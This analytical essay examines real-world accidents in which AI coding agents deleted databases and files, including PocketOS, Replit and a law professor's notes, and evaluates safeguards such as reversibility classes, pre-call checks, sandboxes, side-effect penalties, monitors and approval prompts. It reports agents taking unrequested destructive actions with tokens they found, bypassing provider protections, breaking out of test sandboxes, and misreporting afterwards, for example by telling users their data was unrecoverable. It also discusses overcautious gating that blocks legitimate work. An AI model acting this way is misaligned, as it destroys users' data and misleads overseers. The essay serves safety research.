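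Repeating the task with the word "production" in the database's address could distinguish the two explanations. The change should help an agent that had confused the two databases, but not one that didn't realise what Prisma does to a shadow database.

### When the copy leads back to the original

The September accident is known only from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is about 470 files a second, so a person watching would have had little chance to save much.

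Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a copy and leave the original alone. Cross blames a junction, a Windows folder that links to another folder. If the copy contained a junction to the original project, a command to delete files in the copy would have followed the link and deleted the originals. The agent also erased the project's local Git history, which would otherwise have been the obvious way to recover the files.

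If Cross is right, the agent may have been trying to obey. An instruction to leave the original files alone protects them only if the agent knows which ones they are. A directory listing can show that a folder is a junction, so the agent either didn't look or didn't connect what it saw with the deletion. The instruction alone doesn't prove that the agent understood the danger and went ahead anyway.

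In at least two other accidents, the agent was wrong about what a path referred to. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a collision between variables had the same result. Deleting a temporary directory is normally harmless, and these agents may have correctly predicted the effects of deleting the directory they had in mind.

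### Two accidents that nobody can reconstruct

In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the message he found afterwards, in which Claude wrote that it had deleted the files by accident and that they could not be recovered. Baude got them back through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

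As Cross points out, nobody has disclosed which Claude model this was or how it had access to the files. The command that deleted them isn't public either. Claude may have meant to remove temporary files and used too broad a pattern, or it may have believed it had copies. Without the log, the failure could fall under any of the four questions.

Even less is certain about the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October that an agent had deleted the final cut of the coming season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* traces this to sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said the agent had access to the production server. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not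 AI. Both accounts could be true, for instance if a person gave an agent access it should never have had. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage, which survived. Since it isn't clear that an agent deleted the final cut, it makes little sense to ask what the agent overlooked.

### What an agent's apology is worth

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* told readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot.

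An explanation written after the act is weak evidence of how the agent made its choice. Here the prompt already contained the command, the safety rules and a question from a user who had lost a database, and almost any capable model could write a convincing confession from that. Researchers could test this by inserting the deletion into the history of an agent that never chose it, then asking that agent to explain itself. If it confessed just as fluently, the fluency of the first confession would not be evidence of how the original agent chose.

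Some of the statements could still be confirmed from other evidence.

| What the agent wrote afterwards | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| It didn't check whether environments shared the volume | the log of its tool calls |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation | the log of its tool calls |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | the user's messages |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | only something it wrote before the deletion |

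Only the last statement bears on foresight, and it is the hardest to confirm. The log would look the same whether the agent never thought about production or saw the risk and carried on.

Agents also get plain facts wrong after an accident. Claude told Baude that his files were beyond recovery when Dropbox still had them. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent apologized for a "catastrophic failure". Vanlightly recounts that it also told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. A user who believes such a message may give up on data that still exists.

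### Permissions, backups and blame

Much of the public argument about PocketOS was over who was at fault. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that opinion online turned against Crane. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, read Railway's reply as admitting some of the blame.

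A token that worked only in staging, a delay before the deletion took effect, and an agent that asked first would each have been enough to prevent the loss. Dividing the blame into percentages is therefore not very meaningful.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also had narrower tokens, including ones for a single project and environment, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

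They agree that a volume deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a request from a program deleted it immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), described in *Postgress volume lost* how they had used the same kind of request to delete the wrong one of two volumes and lost production data. The post doesn't mention an agent, so people could evidently make this mistake too. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, so Railway knew about the problem. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

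Toolmakers can remove some dangers entirely. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, Madden (2026) argues that most of these losses are failures of tools more than of agents, and that Prisma 8 prevents them by dropping the shadow database and the command that resets a database. Prisma has an interest in promoting its new version, but Madden has a point about the July accident, since a command for comparing two structures shouldn't be able to empty a live database.

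Permissions determine how much harm a bad choice can do, but they don't explain why the agent made it. The customer who deleted the wrong volume had meant to delete one, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for any deletion, and the agent used a token that Crane had created for another purpose. An employee who did that would deserve some of the blame, even if the company should have secured the token.

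Backups made the biggest difference to how these accidents ended, and the useful ones were out of the agent's reach. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run a destructive command inside a database asked Railway to recover the data as it had for PocketOS. Railway's staff replied that the two cases were very different, because the company keeps a snapshot for when someone deletes a whole volume. PocketOS was therefore also lucky, since Crane might not have got the data back if its agent had deleted the tables instead of the volume.

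### Why a list of accidents gives no rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, but even a list from a disinterested source couldn't show how dangerous agents are. Suppose agents complete $N$ tasks, a share $p$ of the tasks end in damage, and a share $r$ of the damage becomes public. The expected number of reports is then

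$$k = N\,p\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{k}{N\,r}.$$

The list gives only $k$. If $k$ is 188, agents did 10 million tasks and 1% of the accidents became public, then about 1 task in 530 caused damage. If they did a billion tasks and every accident became public, then about 1 task in 5.3 million caused damage. These values of $N$ and $r$ are invented, but the list doesn't rule out either pair.

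A rising number of reports doesn't prove that agents are getting worse, either. If the number of tasks grows tenfold while reports triple, and $r$ stays the same, the accident rate per task has fallen by 70%. We also can't tell from lists of accidents which model is safest. Claude appears in most of the accidents above, but that could be because programmers use it more than other models. The developer in the July case complained that weaker models had never wiped the database. One accident in an unknown number of tasks isn't enough to show that Opus 5 is more reckless than the weaker models, especially since the developer may have given it more access.

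Lists of accidents probably underrepresent delayed, indirect damage because it is less likely to become public. People notice when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, but they may never connect a failed restart with a deletion from weeks earlier. Delayed, indirect effects are also likely to be the hardest for agents to foresee.

Even developers can miss serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic found these cases only because it looked for them. The models were doing hacking exercises,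 so the cases are weak evidence of how an agent would behave when tidying up files.

The entries in a list can also be wrong. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data. Smith (2026) says in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, but Crane's key was for Railway. One of the three reports that the AI Incident Database collected on the July accident dates it to early August, after Antipov had already written about it. Counting these reports as separate accidents would make the total too high.

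### From accidents to tests

A developer can count the runs in its own tests, which solves the problem of the unknown $N$. But an ordinary task rarely gives an agent a chance to do serious damage. If no run in a test of $n$ independent runs causes damage, the highest rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

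Showing that fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in damage would therefore take about 30,000 runs without an accident. It is more practical to put the agent in dangerous situations on purpose and measure how often it goes wrong there. The rate in actual use is roughly

$$p \approx P(\text{dangerous situation}) \times P(\text{damage} \mid \text{dangerous situation}),$$

and a test of this kind measures only the second factor.

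Recreating the PocketOS accident would make a good test. Researchers could build a staging environment with mismatched login details, leave a powerful token in an unrelated file and count how often the agent deletes the production volume. They would also need to do matching runs in which the user asks the agent to delete a disposable volume, and to log whether the agent looks up the volume first.

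Suppose an agent does damage in 1% of such runs, and one real task in 10,000 presents a similar situation. That would mean one accident per million tasks, or about ten a day if people gave agents 10 million tasks daily. This would be more than enough to produce regular news stories about accidents, even though the agent passes its test 99% of the time.

A test also has to cover the route the agent will use to reach the system. When Crane complained, Railway's chief executive replied that this shouldn't be possible and that the company had tests for it. Railway does test its own assistant, which has the user review destructive changes before they take effect. The PocketOS agent, a different product, bypassed those protections by sending its request straight to Railway's servers with a token it had found on disk.

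## Safeguards that do not depend on the agent's foresight

PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept copies that the agent couldn't reach. Those copies would have worked no matter how carefully the agent had thought about the deletion. Other safeguards also work regardless of the agent's foresight, because they respond to something a program can check, such as which tool the agent is calling or whether a saved copy exists.

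### Classing actions by how they can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | changes nothing | act |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | act, then notify |
| R2 | a further action can make up for the change at a known cost | ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
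| R3 | recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | ask every time |
| R4 | nobody can reverse or make up for the change | never act alone |

A program assigns the class from the tool's name and arguments, and any call it doesn't recognize gets R4. A developer can lower the class of a file deletion to R1 by having the harness save a copy first. If the program can't confirm that the copy was saved, the deletion keeps its original class.

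The program followed its rules in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this doesn't show that the classes are right. For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable labels, the class differs from the one the toolmakers' own labels imply, and for 61 of these the difference decides whether the user has to approve the call.

An action isn't necessarily reversible just because it has an undo command. In one test, Waghmare and Sufi undid a Git commit with the documented command, which brought back the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. In another, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the original database exactly but destroyed the other person's row. Reopening a closed browser tab restored the text in plain text boxes in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tried, but not in Safari.

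Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, derive the answer from a map of the domain. A person writes down which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and with what loss. Before each state-changing call, a program searches the map for a sequence $\pi$ of steps that would undo it, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

The program blocks the call if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80. On the company's server, moving a directory might score 0.99 because the agent can move it back, while deleting it would score 0.

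POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. In retail, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. It's also doubtful whether the map helped. In a separate set of runs, a version that found no way to undo any airline booking change, and so refused nearly all of them, gained 0.087 points, while the full version gained 0.080. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm either version prevented.

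### Making a call wait

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put three checks between the model's request and the tool. The first looks for missing required information, such as which employee should receive a bonus. The second tries to confirm the state that the action depends on. In the third, a separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the user authorized this particular action. A failed check blocks the call and reports what is missing. The agent can then ask the user, make one limited check, or hand the decision to a person.

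They compared these checks with a written instruction to be careful, using 120 dangerous scenarios and 24 in which the user had supplied the missing information or approval.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dangerous actions blocked* | | | |
| No policy | 53.3% | 61.7% | 50.8% |
| Written instruction | 83.3% | 75.8% | 63.3% |
| Checks before the call | 90.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
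| *Authorized actions completed* | | | |
| No policy | 79.2% | 29.2% | 91.7% |
| Written instruction | 4.2% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Checks before the call | 91.7% | 79.2% | 75.0% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorized actions because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checks avoided this, although Llama completed fewer authorized actions with them than without any policy. Each of the 24 scenarios is worth about 4 percentage points, so small differences in the lower half mean little.

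But somebody has to specify the checks for every tool. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this manageable for a fixed set of tools but a serious burden for hundreds of different ones. The checks would probably stop an agent from deleting `/srv/reports-old` when the administrator had only told it to free some space. If the administrator then approved the deletion, the call would pass unless someone had thought to add a check that no service keeps its settings there.

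An evidence requirement is most useful when an agent does damage because of pressure rather than ignorance. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which someone blamed the agent's correct work for a later failure. The agent could not get the facts that would have cleared its work, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, a manager blamed the setting that attached a security certificate to a website. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate, then deleted the setting, which took the site off HTTPS.

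Across 14 models, the share of runs that ended in damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs. In more than half of those, it had first cited the evidence in the work's favor, so better recognition alone would not have been enough to prevent the damage.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which without them did damage in 41.9% of runs:

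- A written rule required new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work. Damage fell to 13.2%.
- A gate in the harness withheld irreversible calls until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Damage fell to 11.9%, a cut of about 72%.
- The same gate, active only when the recent transcript suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence, reduced damage to 10.8%, a cut of about 74%.

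But every accusation in the test was false, so a gate that blocked all reversals would have scored perfectly. Real complaints about an agent's work are often justified, and the test doesn't show how much a gate would delay the repairs. The test didn't penalize excessive caution, which may also be why the written rule did so well here, when a similar instruction nearly stopped GPT-4o from acting at all.

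### Permissions, previews, delays and copies

Limiting what an agent can reach requires no judgment about individual calls, but Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that the limits are hard to get right. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

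Blocking particular commands often fails because there are many ways to do the same thing. If the harness blocks its own deletion tool, the agent can run `rm`, and if it blocks `rm`, the agent can delete the file from Python. A sandbox, which restricts the files a command can reach, is more reliable. It also reduces interruptions, since the harness can automatically approve commands that stay inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code. However, sandboxes can block legitimate work such as running tests, and they don't protect the files inside. An agent clearing out `/srv` needs permission to delete files there, which also lets it delete `billing.conf`.

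A dry run lists a command's direct effects without carrying them out. For the deletion, the list would include `billing.conf`, perhaps among thousands of reports, but not the effect on the invoicing service.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive effect. In the other three, the change seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. YoloFS can't hold back an email or a payment, and deleting an old reports directory would look like exactly what the user wanted.

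Delayed deletion and backups don't require anyone to foresee the problem, but someone has to notice it before the copy expires. A 48-hour delay would have saved the PocketOS volume, but it wouldn't save `billing.conf` if the invoicing service next restarts in three weeks. A sensible administrator could trigger any failure early by moving the directory aside and restarting the services at a quiet hour, while the files are still easy to put back. This briefly interrupts the services, but it reveals a dependency that nobody predicted, provided that the restart includes the machine that uses the files.

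### Penalizing lost options

Classes and checks need somebody to describe each tool. An older idea from reinforcement learning is to penalize an agent for closing off possibilities, whatever they are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, connect this with the frame problem, because the aim is to avoid unwanted changes without listing them all. They subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

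$$r - \beta\, d(s; s'), \qquad d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(R(s'; u) - R(s; u),\, 0\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the state after the action, $s'$ is a baseline state, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. In the simplest case, $R(x; u)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $u$ and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then proportional to the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from $s$.

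Suppose `/srv/reports-old` can be in place, archived or deleted, and the baseline is that it stays in place. The agent can reach all three states from the baseline and also after archiving, so archiving has $d = 0$. After deleting it, the agent can't reach two of them, so deletion has $d = 2/3$. If deletion is worth \$50 before the penalty and archiving \$40, as in the earlier example, then with $\beta = 30$ deletion is worth only \$30, and the agent archives without needing to be told about the invoicing service.

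But counting states gives every file the same importance. Suppose there are $n$ files, and the agent can delete them but not recreate them. Deleting $k$ of them leaves $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ possible combinations reachable, so

$$d = 1 - 2^{-k}.$$

Deleting `billing.conf` alone gives a penalty of 0.5, which is lower than the 0.999 for deleting ten worthless temporary files. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people care about them. That would fix the example, but somebody would have to supply the weights, or the agent would have to learn them from human feedback.

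The choice of baseline matters because the world changes without the agent. The obvious baseline is the starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because states with sushi can no longer be reached once the customer has eaten it. On a server, such an agent might stop someone from deleting their own files.

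Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted fixes this but creates another problem. In a second simulation, the agent gets a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

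A third baseline is the situation that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its *last step*. The vase is already safe in that situation, so the agent has no reason to break it. To catch delayed effects, the method also runs the actual and baseline situations forward with the agent idle and compares them. The invoicing service, for example, would fail only in the future that follows the deletion. In the main simulations, agents given the lost-options penalty with this baseline avoided the bad behavior each time.

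Simulating the future, however, requires knowledge of the service, which an agent may lack. The experiments used small grids, an exact simulator, and estimates of reachability between every pair of states, whereas a server with 300 files, each present or absent, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states. Doing nothing also isn't always a neutral comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes, and compared with that crash, spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty.

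A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), allows other measures of what the agent has lost and adjusts the size of the penalty as the agent runs, with a guarantee on how often violations occur. For language agents, however, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested for side effects rather than trying to train them away.

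### Sent messages and harmless steps

Software can restore its own records more easily than it can reverse what people have learned or done. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to an outsider in R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because the recipient may have read it. But they classify a change that merely triggers a notification by how easily someone can reverse the change itself. Another reviewer could reasonably make a different judgment about which effects count.

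Classifying calls one at a time also misses damage that calls cause in combination. Moving `/srv/reports-old` to an archive disk is easy to reverse, and clearing old files off that disk may be routine, but together the two steps destroy `billing.conf`.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give a similar example with private data. A user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable. To detect the problem, their monitor records which files were used to make each new file.

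The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. Of the 80 that depended on a combination of steps, it found 69 with its memory of earlier steps and only 16 without it. When it could block calls, the runs in which an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. When records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain case reduced harmless completions to 77%. The monitor also needs a restriction from the user to check actions against, and nobody had told the agent on the company's server to keep invoicing running.

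### When people approve too much

Many of these safeguards end by asking a person to approve the action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

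The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an administrator would, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, anyone who has clicked through a series of warnings would expect the decline with repetition.

It also means that extra prompts can do harm. Let $q$ be the chance that a call is harmful, $r$ the chance that the person catches it, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of interrupting them. A prompt is worthwhile only if

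$$q\, r\, L > c.$$

If a harmful call causes a \$2,000 loss and interrupting a reviewer costs \$1, asking for approval is worthwhile when at least 1 call in 2,000 is harmful, provided the reviewer catches every harmful call. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, the threshold rises to 1 in 272, and at 5% it rises to 1 in 100. Asking about harmless calls lowers the catch rate for dangerous ones.

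Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and malicious text in a file can't reach it directly. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did.

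This design is weak in the deletion example because the second model doesn't see the output showing that the invoicing service reads `billing.conf`. Later versions receive some more facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work in Git. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent, seven of whose 18 actions went beyond the task. Some participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as deleting or spending. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140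 rules, so they still had to decide on most actions, and they usually approved them.

### Who answers for an approved action

Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these standing rules, 133 had a person's approval. Those 133 would be logged as authorized by the user, but it's much less clear that the user deserves the blame for them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They argue that what an agent may technically do is different from what the user intended, and that repeated approval can reflect fatigue rather than preference. They also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible.

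The information in an approval prompt makes a large difference to how often people approve forbidden actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' requests. The volunteers approved 55% of forbidden actions when they saw a short description of the action, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The rate was 24.2% when the same facts came with a sentence stating the combined consequence, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

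An approver can fairly be held responsible for a consequence that the prompt made plain. If the prompt includes a warning that invoicing will fail at the next restart and the administrator clicks "approve", the responsibility is largely the administrator's. If the prompt shows only the command, while the agent's history contains the path of the settings file, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the prompt and gave the agent its access. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the harness to record each pause, including which condition failed, what the user had said and how the pause was resolved. Such a record would help establish who knew what, but it can only include conditions that somebody had set the harness to check.
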